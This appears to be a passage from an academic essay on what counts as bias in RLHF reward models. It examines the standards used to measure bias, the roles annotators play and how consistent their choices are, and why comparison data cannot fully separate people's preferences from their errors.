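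Which norms apply can depend on a person's role. In one of Kelly's examples, a judge who saw the defendant commit the crime may be an unbiased witness but is not an unbiased juror. Kishore objects that the judge might set aside the earlier belief that the defendant is guilty and follow the evidence in court. In a clearer case, from a review in Public Discourse, a parent at a swimming pool seems callous if she treats her own child's danger with strict impartiality, while a lifeguard who does the same is doing her job.

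Some systematic departures from a norm don't look like bias. A review of Kelly's *Bias* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes a basketball referee who always penalizes the attacking player for a certain kind of collision, although the rules blame the defender. The referee makes the same mistake against both teams, so he seems incompetent but not biased. Kelly discusses similar cases, such as a person who always mispronounces a certain word. He replies that he is refining the concept for theoretical use and doesn't expect it to match ordinary usage everywhere.

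Reward models make both kinds of error. Liu and colleagues showed that when annotators must choose between responses they can't tell apart, the model understates the gaps between responses. This is a statistical bias, but like the referee's mistake, it doesn't favor one kind of answer. A preference for long answers is also a bias in Kelly's sense, since he observes that typical biases involve treating like cases differently. An auditor who reports only an average error can't distinguish these two problems.

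Johnson (2024), in *Varieties of Bias*, defends a more neutral concept. On her account, a bias is whatever guides a system from inconclusive evidence to a definite conclusion. Human vision, for example, assumes that light comes from above and uses this to infer depth from shading. Learning algorithms need similar assumptions to make predictions about cases they weren't trained on. Without them, a reward model could not score new responses, so in this sense an unbiased reward model would be useless. Kelly (2025), in *In Defense of Bias*, replies that many typical cases of bias are not best understood as responses to inconclusive evidence.

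### Three roles for annotators

If a developer has to choose a standard, the choice should affect how the developer treats annotators. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for them. Annotators can extend the developer's judgment to cases the developer has no time to decide. They can provide evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they can exercise authority, as a "mini-legislature" whose decisions bind the developer because its members represent the public.

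Each role has an example in practice. The InstructGPT researchers wrote that they were aligning the system to their own preferences, and they used 75% agreement with their own labels as a soft cutoff when selecting annotators. Coyne classifies this as extension. Anthropic's early RLHF researchers mostly let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, hoping to benefit from the wisdom of the crowd. This approach treats annotators as a source of evidence. For authority, Coyne cites jury learning, in which developers must decide which groups should determine a classifier's output, and in what proportions.

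The table applies Coyne's account to the treatment of individual choices.

| Role | What counts as an error | Who may overrule an annotator | Is agreement a sign of quality? | How to combine labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | A choice the designers would not make | The designers, whenever they disagree | Yes | A single verdict is usually enough |
| Evidence about a fact | A choice that gets the fact wrong | Someone with better evidence | Yes | A single verdict is usually enough |
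| Evidence about community opinion | A panel result that misstates the community's views | Someone with better evidence of those views | No | Keep the share on each side |
| Authority | Only a choice outside any reasonable reading of the question | Not the designers, once they have delegated the decision | No | By a fair procedure, perhaps majority rule |

Suppose 60% of annotators pick L and 40% pick S. If their job is to extend the designers' judgment, and the designers want factual errors corrected, then the 60% who picked L made a mistake, and the designers can replace their labels.

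If the annotators are giving evidence about which answer is more accurate, the designers need a reason to trust or distrust the majority. Coyne cites Condorcet's jury theorem as a defense of majority verdicts on facts. If 101 annotators judge independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But if each is right only 40% of the time, because L's error is easy to miss, the majority is right only about 2% of the time. Agreement is a sign of quality only when annotators do better than chance and don't share misconceptions.

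If the developer wants to know what the community thinks, nobody has made an error. The finding is the 60%, and reducing it to "L wins" discards most of that information. Finally, if the annotators have authority, a vote could settle the matter, but this panel has no standing to hold one because it overrepresents group A. A representative panel would choose S under majority rule.

The 40% who picked S are therefore noise if the developer wants the model to learn a single house view that labelers relay imperfectly, but they are data if the developer is measuring opinion. Training on majority labels enlarges the learned gap, and whether that is a bias also depends on the developer's aim. It is a bias if the correct gap reflects how opinion divides. If the designers firmly prefer L and the dissenting votes are mistakes, the larger gap moves the model closer to the designers' view.

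Mixing the roles causes problems. For example, annotators can't represent the public if the developer removes those who disagree with the company. Coyne allows some combinations, such as when designers want the system to follow community opinion, so that extending their judgment means tracking that opinion. But instructions often leave the role unclear. InstructGPT's annotators had to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne notes that they could have applied company policy, community standards or their own sense of the words. He suggests that this confusion may partly explain why annotators so often disagree. If so, some of their disagreement is about which standard to apply rather than which answer is better.

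### Splitting annotation by dimension

Coyne recommends that developers replace one overall verdict with separate judgments on separate qualities, each with its own annotators and instructions. Annotators checking the accuracy of a medication dose should give evidence about a fact, while those judging offensive language should give evidence about community opinion. Designers can largely decide the tone, since their ownership of the product gives them a claim to decide how it talks. Whether a chatbot should take a stance on a political controversy calls for authority. Coyne's example is who won the 2020 US election. That question has a factual answer, but he thinks the public deserves a say in whether the system should state it or decline to engage.

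This would help with L and S, because an annotator could record that L is friendlier and S is more accurate. But the developer would still have to combine the two judgments into one reward. Suppose L is 2 points behind on accuracy and 1 point ahead on friendliness. With equal weights, S leads by 1. If friendliness counts three times as much as accuracy, L leads by 1. Coyne acknowledges the problem and replies that any single reward contains such weights, whether or not anyone chose them. He adds that we can also ask whether designers, evidence or representatives should settle the weights. That is a fair reply, but someone still has to choose a standard for setting them.

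### Standards that fit a social role

One way to set the weights is to ask what the system is for. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI systems should be aligned with standards that suit their social roles, not with preferences as such.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an annotator who judges how well a response follows instructions is making a "goodness-of-a-kind" judgment, like judging whether something is a good knife, rather than reporting a personal wish. Such a judgment depends on a standard for things of that kind, and the annotator's choice is evidence of how the standard applies. On this account, RLHF already trains systems toward standards such as helpfulness and harmlessness, although its developers describe the result as alignment with human preferences.

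They also argue that preferences make a poor target for a system that helps someone over a long period. People's preferences change, depend on context and adapt to circumstances, including oppressive or addictive ones. Aligning the system with informed preferences deals with changes that come from learning, but a person who deliberately takes up a new way of life isn't necessarily better informed than before. A developer needs some further standard to decide which of that person's preferences to serve.

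Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose the ideal of a good assistant as the standard for a general-purpose chatbot. A narrower system would have a narrower standard. A good assistant admits uncertainty about what the user wants and respects the user's values, even where they conflict with an immediate request. When a choice is hard, it helps the user make an informed decision without pretending to know which option is best. It also considers other people's interests and might refuse to help harm them.

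This ideal probably favors S, since someone who relies on an assistant for facts is poorly served by one that repeats their mistakes. But it doesn't specify by how much, so we can say that a model with a gap of +0.405 is biased toward L, but not whether the bias is 0.5 or 5. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept numerical rewards for narrow tasks, where people are willing to trade one value against another, but doubt that a single reward function can cover everything a general assistant does. Someone who adopts their view may have to give up an exact measure of bias for many prompts.

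Someone also has to choose the role standards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake in a system to negotiate them. In their example, users say they would enjoy a chatbot that can generate copyrighted stories. Adding up those answers would favor building it, but copyright holders could reasonably object, and a fair agreement might give them a veto. *Positive Alignment* (2026) takes up the proposal and likewise allows role-appropriate standards to override preferences in some circumstances.

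### When developers certify their own models

The main objection to this view is that it lets a developer avoid any finding of bias by choosing a suitable standard. A developer whose model outputs +0.405 can choose the annotators' choices as the standard and report no bias. If the model outputs 0, the developer can instead choose a standard under which length and agreement should make no difference. In the extreme case, the developer could use the model's own scores as the standard, and then every model would be unbiased.

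In a subtler and more realistic case, a developer who likes L might dismiss annotators who pick S too often. Most members of group B would soon be gone. If only A remained, L's win share would be 70% and the correct gap +0.847. A model that learned this gap would match its annotators perfectly, and the developer could truthfully say so. The public might think this meant that independent people had approved the model's behavior. Coyne warns of "responsibility laundering", in which a company advertises its annotators as experts or representatives while keeping control over their judgments. A developer who admits to using its own standard at least remains responsible for the result.

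Publishing the standard is the most direct remedy. If a developer states before training which population, instructions and aggregation rule define the correct scores, it can't pick a more convenient standard afterward. Outsiders can also see what a claim of zero bias covers. But a published standard can still be bad, or too vague to constrain anybody. A developer that promises a "helpful, truthful, and harmless" model can still decide that L's friendliness makes it the more helpful answer.

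If bias is relative to a standard, the developer's standard has no special status, and outsiders can challenge it. A consumer group, for example, can measure the same model against the users' choices and report a bias of +0.606. The group needs the model's scores and a sample of users to do this. To find out where the bias came from, it would also need the training data, which, as Danks and London note, developers often don't disclose. Outside challenge is necessary even when developers are honest. According to Kelly, people who examine themselves tend to apply their own norms and find that they comply, which helps explain why they notice bias more readily in others. But the consumer group also has its own norms, and a second measurement doesn't show whose standard should prevail.

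A third remedy is to limit which standards a developer may legitimately choose. Examples include Kelly's requirement that norms be genuine, Coyne's argument that annotators should give evidence when a question has a factual answer, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' demand for standards that no stakeholder can reasonably reject. These limits rule out the model's own scores as a reference, and probably the panel from which the developer removed group B, at least if the developer claims to speak for users.

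People disagree about the limits as well. According to *Against Coercion* (2026), even moral philosophers, legal scholars and medical ethicists could not agree on a single list of values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that where real agreement is missing, developers can use the norms people would hypothetically agree to. They add that stakeholders can also run separate systems where these do little harm to others, or settle for minimal safety standards. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) adds that working out an ideal agreement takes a lot of effort, and proposes approximations that take less. If the developer does the approximating, however, it can again certify its own model. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues fear a "tyranny of creator values" if one powerful system tried to serve everyone's combined preferences, and a hypothetical agreement that only the creator has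 worked out carries a similar risk.

Limits on the choice of standard can also restrain critics more than developers. *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* argues that accusing an algorithm of bias in public debate amounts to a moral demand to fix it, and that such demands are permissible only if nobody could reasonably disagree with them. Its example is a bank's algorithm that predicts repayment accurately but lends less to an ethnic minority, whose members have lower incomes and poorer credit because of past injustice. Whether this is bias depends on disputed theories of justice, and when reasonable people disagree, the least demanding theory applies. Under this rule, critics of a chatbot's tone could demand little change to its reward model. They could still object to L's factual error, because people who accept the error are missing evidence, so their disagreement doesn't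 count as reasonable in the required sense.

Of the three remedies, only limiting the choice of standard answers the objection in principle, and accepting that limit changes the view. Bias is still relative to a standard, but a standard can be wrong even if someone has chosen it.

### Qualifying the word or dropping it

Danks and London want speakers to name the standard when they call something "biased". A reward model would then be described as "biased toward long answers relative to users' choices". They come close to giving up the word "unbiased". They say its meaning is no longer clear when every option violates some norm, because the word suggests a goal that nobody can reach.

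Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, argues against recognizing a non-pejorative sense of "bias". Kelly understands him to suggest that every non-evaluative use is a misuse, and rejects this. If Berker is right, statisticians who call an estimator biased without criticizing it are using the wrong word. *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* raises the practical concern that listeners may hear an accusation where the speaker meant only a measurement, and that a useful social norm against discrimination might weaken if the word lost its negative force.

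A more radical step would be to drop the word "biased" from technical reports and give only the model's difference from each reference. These figures contain all the statistical information the word could convey, but they don't show which difference a developer should reduce. Critics who call a model biased usually mean that somebody ought to fix it. Without the word, they would have to say so separately and defend the standard they have in mind.

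## Whether annotators have stable preferences, and whether errors can be told apart from them

Nearly every reference described so far starts from what people prefer. This assumes that annotators have preferences about the responses, and that these stay much the same however and whenever someone asks. Anyone who measures bias against reflective preferences also has to work out which choices were mistakes. If L, the long agreeable answer, wins 60% of its comparisons with S, the short correction, the recorded choices don't show whether the annotators liked L, overlooked its error, or had no opinion and picked something to finish the task.

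### Answers from people without an opinion

Some of the earliest evidence that people answer questions they have no view on comes from political surveys. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), Converse analyzed interviews in which the same Americans answered the same policy questions at intervals of about two years. On a typical question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side both times, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had answered at random. Party loyalty was far more stable than any policy opinion.

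Suppose some people have a fixed opinion and everyone else answers at random. If a fraction f answers at random, the share who take the same side twice is 1 − f/2. If that share is 0.65, f is 0.7, so seven people in ten had no opinion to report. The model also predicts that people who switch sides between the first and second interviews will answer the third at random. This was almost exactly right for a question about the government's role in housing and electric power, and roughly right for the others, where a few people seem to have really changed their minds.

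Researchers now call such answers non-attitudes. Zaller and Feldman (1992) note that other scholars have strongly challenged Converse's conclusion that they are common. A vague question can produce unstable answers even from people with settled views.

In preference data, non-attitudes pull reward gaps toward zero, as other random errors do. Suppose that 30% of annotators have a real opinion about L and S, and 80% of those prefer L. The rest choose at random. L's win share is 0.3 × 0.80 + 0.7 × 0.50 = 0.59, which gives a gap of +0.364. Among the annotators who have an opinion, the gap is +1.386. The smaller figure is the right one for a developer who only wants to predict annotators' choices, but one who wants to know what people think needs the larger figure and can't calculate it without finding out who chose at random.

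### Choices that depend on the question

In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic predicted that people would choose one bet over another and still put a higher price on the bet they had rejected. They found this in several studies, including one in a Las Vegas casino. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) gives a typical pair of bets from the casino. The safer bet offered an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The long shot offered a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Each bet is worth 9 chips on average.

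People chose the two bets about equally often. When asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, about 88% set a higher price on the long shot, including 87% of those who had chosen the safer bet. The likely explanation is that people choosing between bets attend mostly to the chance of winning, while people naming a price start from the amount they could win and don't lower it enough.

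Economists saw this as a threat to their theory of choice. David Grether and Charles Plott designed experiments to discredit the result, using special incentives and controlling for many possible flaws, but the reversals persisted. Later researchers eliminated them, but only in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Paid annotators who compare chatbot responses normally face no such penalties.

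Slovic concludes that people often construct their preferences while answering, so a preference may not exist before someone asks about it.

Developers collect both direct choices and numerical ratings. If annotators chose S over L but gave L the higher rating, the two methods would imply reward gaps with opposite signs. Someone who wants the model to match annotators' choices can make the method part of the reference, so that the correct gap is the one that fits choices between two responses shown side by side under given instructions. That reference is measurable but narrower, since chatbot users usually see only one answer. The problem is harder for someone who wants the model to match reflective preferences. The casino gamblers knew all the odds and payoffs, so more information would not have shown which of their answers expressed what they really wanted.

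### How consistent annotators are

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should check whether annotations express preferences at all before debating how to combine them. They accept that annotators often have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. They are mainly concerned with value judgments, such as whether a response is harmful or politically neutral.

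Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent ratings in two datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbot responses during conversations. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people each rated the same 150 prompts for harm on a scale from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues used a text-similarity model to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent in PRISM and 240 of 673 (35.7%) in PluriHarms.

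People may have had good reason for many of the differences counted in these rates. In 71 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs, the chatbot's responses were not identical, and an annotator who scores two different answers differently may prefer one of them. The rate also depends heavily on which pairs are selected. In a much wider pool of PRISM pairs with the same similarity threshold, 55% were inconsistent.

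The PluriHarms pairs come from only seven pairs of prompts, each rated by up to 100 people. The researchers judged that three of these made the same request in different words, and that in the other four, one prompt was more harmful. For those four, annotators rated the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher in 106 of 392 cases, as the researchers thought they should, but these cases are included in the 35.7% counted as inconsistent. The three equivalent pairs are better evidence of inconsistency. In them, 29% of the paired ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a rewording of it.

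For a stricter test, Ghafouri and colleagues went back to PRISM and kept only the inconsistent cases in which the prompt, the response and the chatbot were all the same. They found 44, with an average difference of 35 points, and sorted them by what they thought had gone wrong.

| Classification | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: no preference to report | 25 | An ordinary reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
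| Constructed preference: the score depends on what comes to mind | 14 | A noncommittal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact: confusion or inattention | 4 | A reply that only repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person scored 63 and 85 |

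The repeated ratings show that some annotators give very different scores to the same text. The classification is less certain, as Ghafouri and colleagues partly acknowledge, because it rests on their own judgment of what a person could plausibly care about. All 18 cases involving greetings and small talk were classified as non-attitudes, but this is partly a result of the method, because the researchers had looked for non-attitudes in content that gives nobody a reason for a preference. Some of these annotators may also have been scoring the conversation so far, since a polite "you're welcome" might deserve a lower score after bad advice than after good advice.

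Only four of the 44 cases involved contested values, and none of those four was a non-attitude. The clearest evidence of missing preferences therefore comes from greetings, although the argument is mainly about values. The cases were also all inconsistent ratings, so they don't show how often people contradict themselves.

### What happens when developers remove inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out the most inconsistent annotators reverses the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts and shifts average ratings by more than 13 points. They used a different measure of inconsistency for this analysis, comparing how much a person's ratings varied among prompts on one theme, such as privacy, with how much they varied among prompts drawn at random from all those the person had rated.

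Both headline figures overstate the effect of filtering. The more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average than the less consistent half, so removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about half as much, 6.6 points. The researchers also simulated panels of five annotators per prompt. Drawing panels only from the more consistent half changed the majority verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11 (7.3%). The 18.6% appears to be the sum of these two percentages.

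This measure also seems unlikely to identify unreliable people. Li and colleagues deliberately wrote prompts that range from harmless to clearly harmful. An annotator who gives every privacy prompt a 90 will look consistent, while one who gives 20 to a question about how schools keep records and 95 to a request for a particular pupil's file will look inconsistent, despite probably having read the prompts more carefully. Removing annotators like the second one could bias the reward model toward severity. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is an open question whether filtering by their measures improves reward models.

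Repeating some items on purpose would give much better evidence. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that 5 to 8% of each annotator's items should be repeats, with at least 20 other items in between. In their example, repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. But repeats can't detect every problem. If one annotator always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both will answer the repeated items consistently, though they are answering different questions.

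### Picking one response three times out of four

Inconsistent answers can still contain information about what a person wants. Someone who picks A over B 75% of the time has a weak preference for A, which the Bradley-Terry model represents as a reward gap of 1.10. The political scientist John Zaller's account of opinion supports this reading. He proposed that people hold many considerations on a topic and answer from whichever ones come to mind, so how often they take each side reflects the balance of those considerations.

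Ghafouri and colleagues agree that this reply is often right for constructed preferences, but they argue that the same figure of 75% can arise for reasons unrelated to the person's values. The person may have no preference, or may be responding to something the model shouldn't learn, such as the order of the responses.

Suppose an annotator has no preference between L and S but picks whichever comes first 75% of the time. If the interface always puts L first, L wins 75% of the comparisons, and the fitted reward gap is 1.10 purely because of position. If the interface randomizes the order, L wins 50% and the fitted gap is correctly 0. When annotators do have a preference, however, randomizing makes the fitted gap too small. With a true gap of +0.405 and the same position bias, L wins 81.8% of comparisons when it comes first and 33.3% when it comes second. The average is 57.6%, which gives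 a fitted gap of only +0.305.

The PluriHarms ratings contain both kinds of inconsistency. For two versions of a question about finding security flaws in software, 22% of annotators gave scores more than 30 points apart, but the averages were nearly equal, at 48.2 and 49.3, because the differences went in both directions and mostly canceled out. For the two reactor prompts, 24% gave scores that far apart, but the averages were 79.6 and 64.7. If the prompts are equivalent, the wording biased the average by about 15 points, and recruiting more people wouldn't remove that bias.

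Unstable individual preferences don't by themselves prevent a reward model from matching the annotators' choices, because the share of a large panel that prefers one response can be steady even if each member wavers. The problem is worse when wording, order or the form of the question moves many people in the same direction, because the developer then has to decide which version of the question counts.

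Developers could add terms for each annotator and item to their noise model. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such models exist, but argue that a response with no information about values needs different treatment from one that is informative under a particular wording. Developers can't tell these cases apart from one answer per item, which is a good reason to collect answers to repeated and reworded items.

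### Several explanations for the same choices

Even when an annotator's choices are perfectly stable, the choices alone don't show which are mistakes. An annotator might always pick L on first reading but always pick S after reading a fact-check. Most of us would say that this person wants accurate answers and misses factual errors unless someone points them out, but other explanations also fit the choices.

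| Explanation | Preferred answer before the fact-check | Preferred answer after the fact-check | How the person decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic error | S | S | Tries to pick the preferred answer, but is misled when an error is hidden |
| Full rationality | L | S | Always picks the preferred answer |
| Habit | Neither | Neither | Follows a fixed routine |
| Reversed | L | L | Tries to avoid the preferred answer, but is misled when an error is hidden |

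The explanation in every row predicts every choice, but a developer who wants to satisfy this person should always produce S if the annotator errs systematically and always produce L if the reversed explanation is right.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that this ambiguity exists for any observed behavior. The paper describes a person by a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behavior and contains all the person's biases. Any reward function can be paired with a planner that outputs the observed behavior, because the planner can ignore the reward function and always output that behavior.

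The result holds even if we know what the person would do in every possible situation, so collecting more choices doesn't help. Whatever policy an AI system follows, some reward function consistent with the observed behavior would make that policy fall short of the best achievable result by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

When several theories fit the same data, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. A planner and a matching reward function together reproduce the person's behavior, so a program that generates both can't be much shorter than the shortest program that generates the behavior alone. The full-rationality and habit explanations add almost nothing to that length, because under the first the person wants exactly what they do, and under the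 second they do it regardless of what they want. Both are therefore among the simplest explanations. The reversed explanation is about as simple as the one with systematic error, since it only adds a minus sign in front of the reward function and another in front of the planner.

These results assume a reasonable programming language, because someone could design a language in which the right explanation is very short. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the explanation we would find sensible is more complex than the simplest ones. It has to specify how strong each human bias is in each situation. In one experiment, for example, thinking about an irrelevant number influenced what people would pay for goods, and the influence seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

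People often agree when they judge one another's wants and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we must share assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behavior. They call these assumptions normative because we can't derive them from observation. The assumptions also vary. In a 1984 study, Americans and Indians explained the same behavior in systematically different ways. In a 1974 experiment, people disagreed about the rational answer to a puzzle about risk, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other answer.

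The theorem shows that what we know about annotators' preferences doesn't come from their choices alone, and that a developer who corrects annotators' mistakes is relying on an assumption about which choices are mistakes.

### A bias that all annotators share

The same limit applies to ordinary preference data. Fully rational annotators who favor L by 0.405 will pick it 60% of the time. Annotators who favor S by 0.619 on reflection but have a bias of 1.024 toward long, agreeable answers will also pick L 60% of the time, because −0.619 + 1.024 = 0.405.

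Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, work out exactly what such data leave open. Their method extends direct preference optimization. The developer names an attribute that should not influence the policy, such as length, and the method gives each annotator k a bias θₖ toward responses that have it. If L is long and S is short, annotator k picks L with probability

σ(r(L) − r(S) + θₖ).

When both responses are long or both are short, the length bias cancels and the choice depends only on the reward gap. These comparisons help rank long answers against one another and short answers against one another. Only comparisons between a long and a short answer can show how the two groups compare, and the bias affects those comparisons.

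Ferrara and colleagues prove that the choices determine how much more biased one annotator is than another, provided that enough annotators have judged the same mixed comparisons to link them all. The choices don't determine the average bias, because we can subtract a constant from every annotator's bias and add it to the reward of every long response without changing any predicted choice.

Members of group A pick the long answer, L, 70% of the time, and members of group B pick it 20% of the time. Their log odds of picking L are +0.847 and −1.386, so A must be more biased toward long answers than B by 2.234 in log odds. Infinitely many explanations fit these choices equally well.

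| Reward gap between L and S | A's bias toward long answers | B's bias toward long answers |
|---|---|---|
| +0.847 | 0 | −2.234 |
| −0.269 | +1.117 | −1.117 |
| −1.386 | +2.234 | 0 |

In the first row, A judges correctly and B is prejudiced against long answers. In the last row, B judges correctly and A is prejudiced in favor of long answers. The middle row splits the error equally between them. The developer's choice of row can greatly change the trained policy. Moving an amount c from the shared bias into the reward multiplies the policy's odds of giving a long response over an otherwise identical short one by exp(c/β), where β is the strength of the drift penalty. With c = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the odds increase by a factor of 148, while the predicted choices stay the same.

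A related proposition explains why shared biases are the dangerous ones. Ordinary training can teach the policy a bias that all annotators share, such as favoring length as if it were a sign of quality, because the policy has access to the prompt and the response. The policy can't represent how individual annotators differ from the average bias, since the annotator's identity isn't one of its inputs.

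Ferrara and colleagues tested the method with 60 simulated annotators who favored responses signed with certain names. The starting policy used a woman's name half the time. Standard direct preference optimization raised that share to 96% in a small language model, while their method kept it to about 55%. The estimated biases of individual annotators correlated with the true biases at 0.95 or higher.

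This doesn't contradict the theorem. A correlation stays the same when every estimate shifts by the same amount, so it can't confirm the average bias. Training began from the starting policy with all biases set to zero, which pushed most of the shared preference for the names into the bias terms. This worked because the starting policy was balanced. If it had favored one group of names, the method would by default have preserved that preference.

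With 227 real annotators, standard training lengthened the small model's answers by 96 tokens (word-pieces), and the new method removed about half of the increase. Nobody knows how much of the increase was a mistake, since longer answers are sometimes better. Ferrara and colleagues accept this and say that how much to remove is a normative decision, which the labels don't determine.

### Assumptions and evidence that can separate wants from errors

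The simplest way to separate errors from preferences is to assume a particular kind of error. The Bradley-Terry model, for example, treats every error as random rather than systematic. Other researchers assume specific biases, such as giving too much weight to immediate rewards, and estimate the size of the bias together with the person's preferences. This works if the assumption is right, but otherwise the developer can become very confident in the wrong reward function.

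A developer can use tasks with known answers to test an assumption about error. Suppose the developer asks annotators which of two answers is more accurate, without telling them that the two are equally accurate. If annotators pick the longer one 65% of the time, they have a bias of log(0.65/0.35) = +0.619 toward length on this task. Subtracting this bias from the observed gap between L and S gives 0.405 − 0.619 = −0.214, which favors S.

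That correction assumes that the same bias operates when annotators judge answers as a whole, which may not be true. Some people like long answers because they want the detail, and the subtraction would treat that preference as an error too. The test is therefore most useful where annotators' only aim is to get a fact right. Ferrara and colleagues similarly suggest estimating their undetermined average from a small set of judgments by annotators known to be unbiased, but someone still has to establish that those annotators are unbiased.

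Another approach is to measure what annotators believe, since two annotators who want the same thing can choose differently if their beliefs differ. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) studies annotators' beliefs about how capable the AI system is. In one of its examples, a safe move earns nothing, while a risky move leads to a point where the right action earns 10 and the wrong one loses 10. An annotator who expects the system to act correctly 80% of the time values the risky move at 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = +6 and prefers it. An annotator who expects only 30% values it at −4 and prefers the safe move.

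The researchers tested whether this happens with real people by showing them pairs of videos of a simulated self-driving car, one with faster driving and one with more cautious driving. Beforehand, one group watched the car drive well, a second watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched neither. After attention checks, each group had 46 people. Those who had watched the car crash favored cautious driving more than those who had watched it drive well (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the group that watched neither video. The analysis used only answers that participants gave with extremely high confidence.

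Since Dandekar and colleagues assigned people to groups at random, the better explanation is that the crash video changed what people expected of the car. A developer who ignored beliefs would conclude instead that the people who saw the crash care more about safety. The same design would work for L and S. The developer could give a fact-check to a random half of the annotators and compare the two halves. Asking annotators whether they noticed the mistake would be easier but less reliable, because those who notice it may also have different tastes.

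Using annotators' beliefs to tell errors from preferences still requires the assumption that accurate information usually helps people choose what they want. Without it, a skeptic can say that the fact-check changed what annotators wanted, or pressured them into a different choice, as in the full-rationality explanation above. For plain matters of fact, the assumption is about as safe as one of this kind can be.

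Evidence about how a person reaches a decision could also help tell errors from preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who holds a strong hand at poker and matches Bob's bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and have judged from his confidence that he has the better hand. Her action is the same either way, but anyone who could follow her reasoning, and knew what each step in it stood for, could tell what she wanted. Researchers can't yet read an annotator's reasoning this way, and written explanations are only a partial substitute, since people may not know why they chose as they did.

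### Whether a rational chooser lies underneath

Methods that subtract errors from choices assume that a true preference remains. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) challenges this assumption in behavioral economics. Behavioral economists often treat a person as a rational agent with consistent preferences, inside a psychological shell that distorts those preferences when the person chooses, and then try to remove the shell's effects. The paper argues that economists have offered no psychological account of this inner agent and no good reason to believe that its consistent preferences exist.

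One of their arguments uses a cafeteria where customers tend to take whichever of cake or fruit is at the front of the display. A customer could do this without making any error of reasoning, because cake may be more tempting when it is at the front, and wanting what is tempting is not a mistake in logic. So even if we know that a customer reasons perfectly, we can't work out from that whether they really prefer cake or fruit, and there may be no answer that holds for every display.

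The objection is strong when annotators' choices depend on order, wording or the form of the question. A developer who calls one set of choices distorted and another true has usually just picked one. The objection also casts doubt on full-information accounts of a person's good, at least where differences in information don't explain why the choices vary.

The objection is much weaker against correcting factual mistakes. We don't need an inner rational agent to explain why an annotator drops L after learning that it contains an error. The annotator had an aim, found out that L didn't serve it, and chose again.

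For the remaining cases, a developer can check which preferences hold when the question is presented differently, such as with the responses in the opposite order. If L wins 60% of comparisons when it comes first and 55% when it comes second, annotators prefer it in either order, and a model that scores S higher is biased against L by this standard. If L wins 60% when first but only 45% when second, the correct gap is +0.405 in one order and −0.201 in the other. Averaging the two shares is a reasonable convention for training and gives 52.5%, or a gap of +0.100, but the annotators have no preference for L that holds in both orders.

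## Whether comparisons can reveal a population's average preference

If each comparison comes from a different anonymous person, even unlimited data from the right population can leave the average of people's reward gaps undetermined. This can happen even if annotators have stable preferences and make only random errors, and everyone agrees that this average is the correct reward gap.

### Two populations that make the same choices

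Take L, the long agreeable answer, and S, the short correction, and let each person choose by the Bradley-Terry model with their own gap. In population 1, everyone has a gap of +0.405. In population 2, three quarters of people have a gap of +1.386 and the rest have a gap of −8, perhaps because L's mistake would cost them a lot of money. L's win shares are

population 1: σ(0.405) = 0.60

population 2: 0.75 × σ(1.386) + 0.25 × σ(−8) = 0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.0003 = 0.60

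and the average gaps are

population 1: +0.405

population 2: 0.75 × 1.386 − 0.25 × 8 = −0.960.

The win shares differ by less than a hundredth of a percentage point, and a tiny change to the 1.386 would make them equal. Standard training outputs +0.405 for both populations, which is correct for the first and has a bias of +1.365 for the second. No method can be correct for both, because both populations produce the same data. A method that output the midpoint, −0.277, would be off by 0.683 for each population.

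The mistake matters more after training. If the starting policy is equally likely to produce L and S, and the drift penalty is β = 0.1, training on the fitted gap makes L about 58 times as likely as S. Training on the true average in population 2 would make S nearly 15,000 times as likely as L.

Because the logistic curve flattens out, L's win share would hardly change if the minority's gap were −800 instead of −8, but the average gap would fall to −199. The error therefore has no upper bound unless we limit how strong people's preferences can be.

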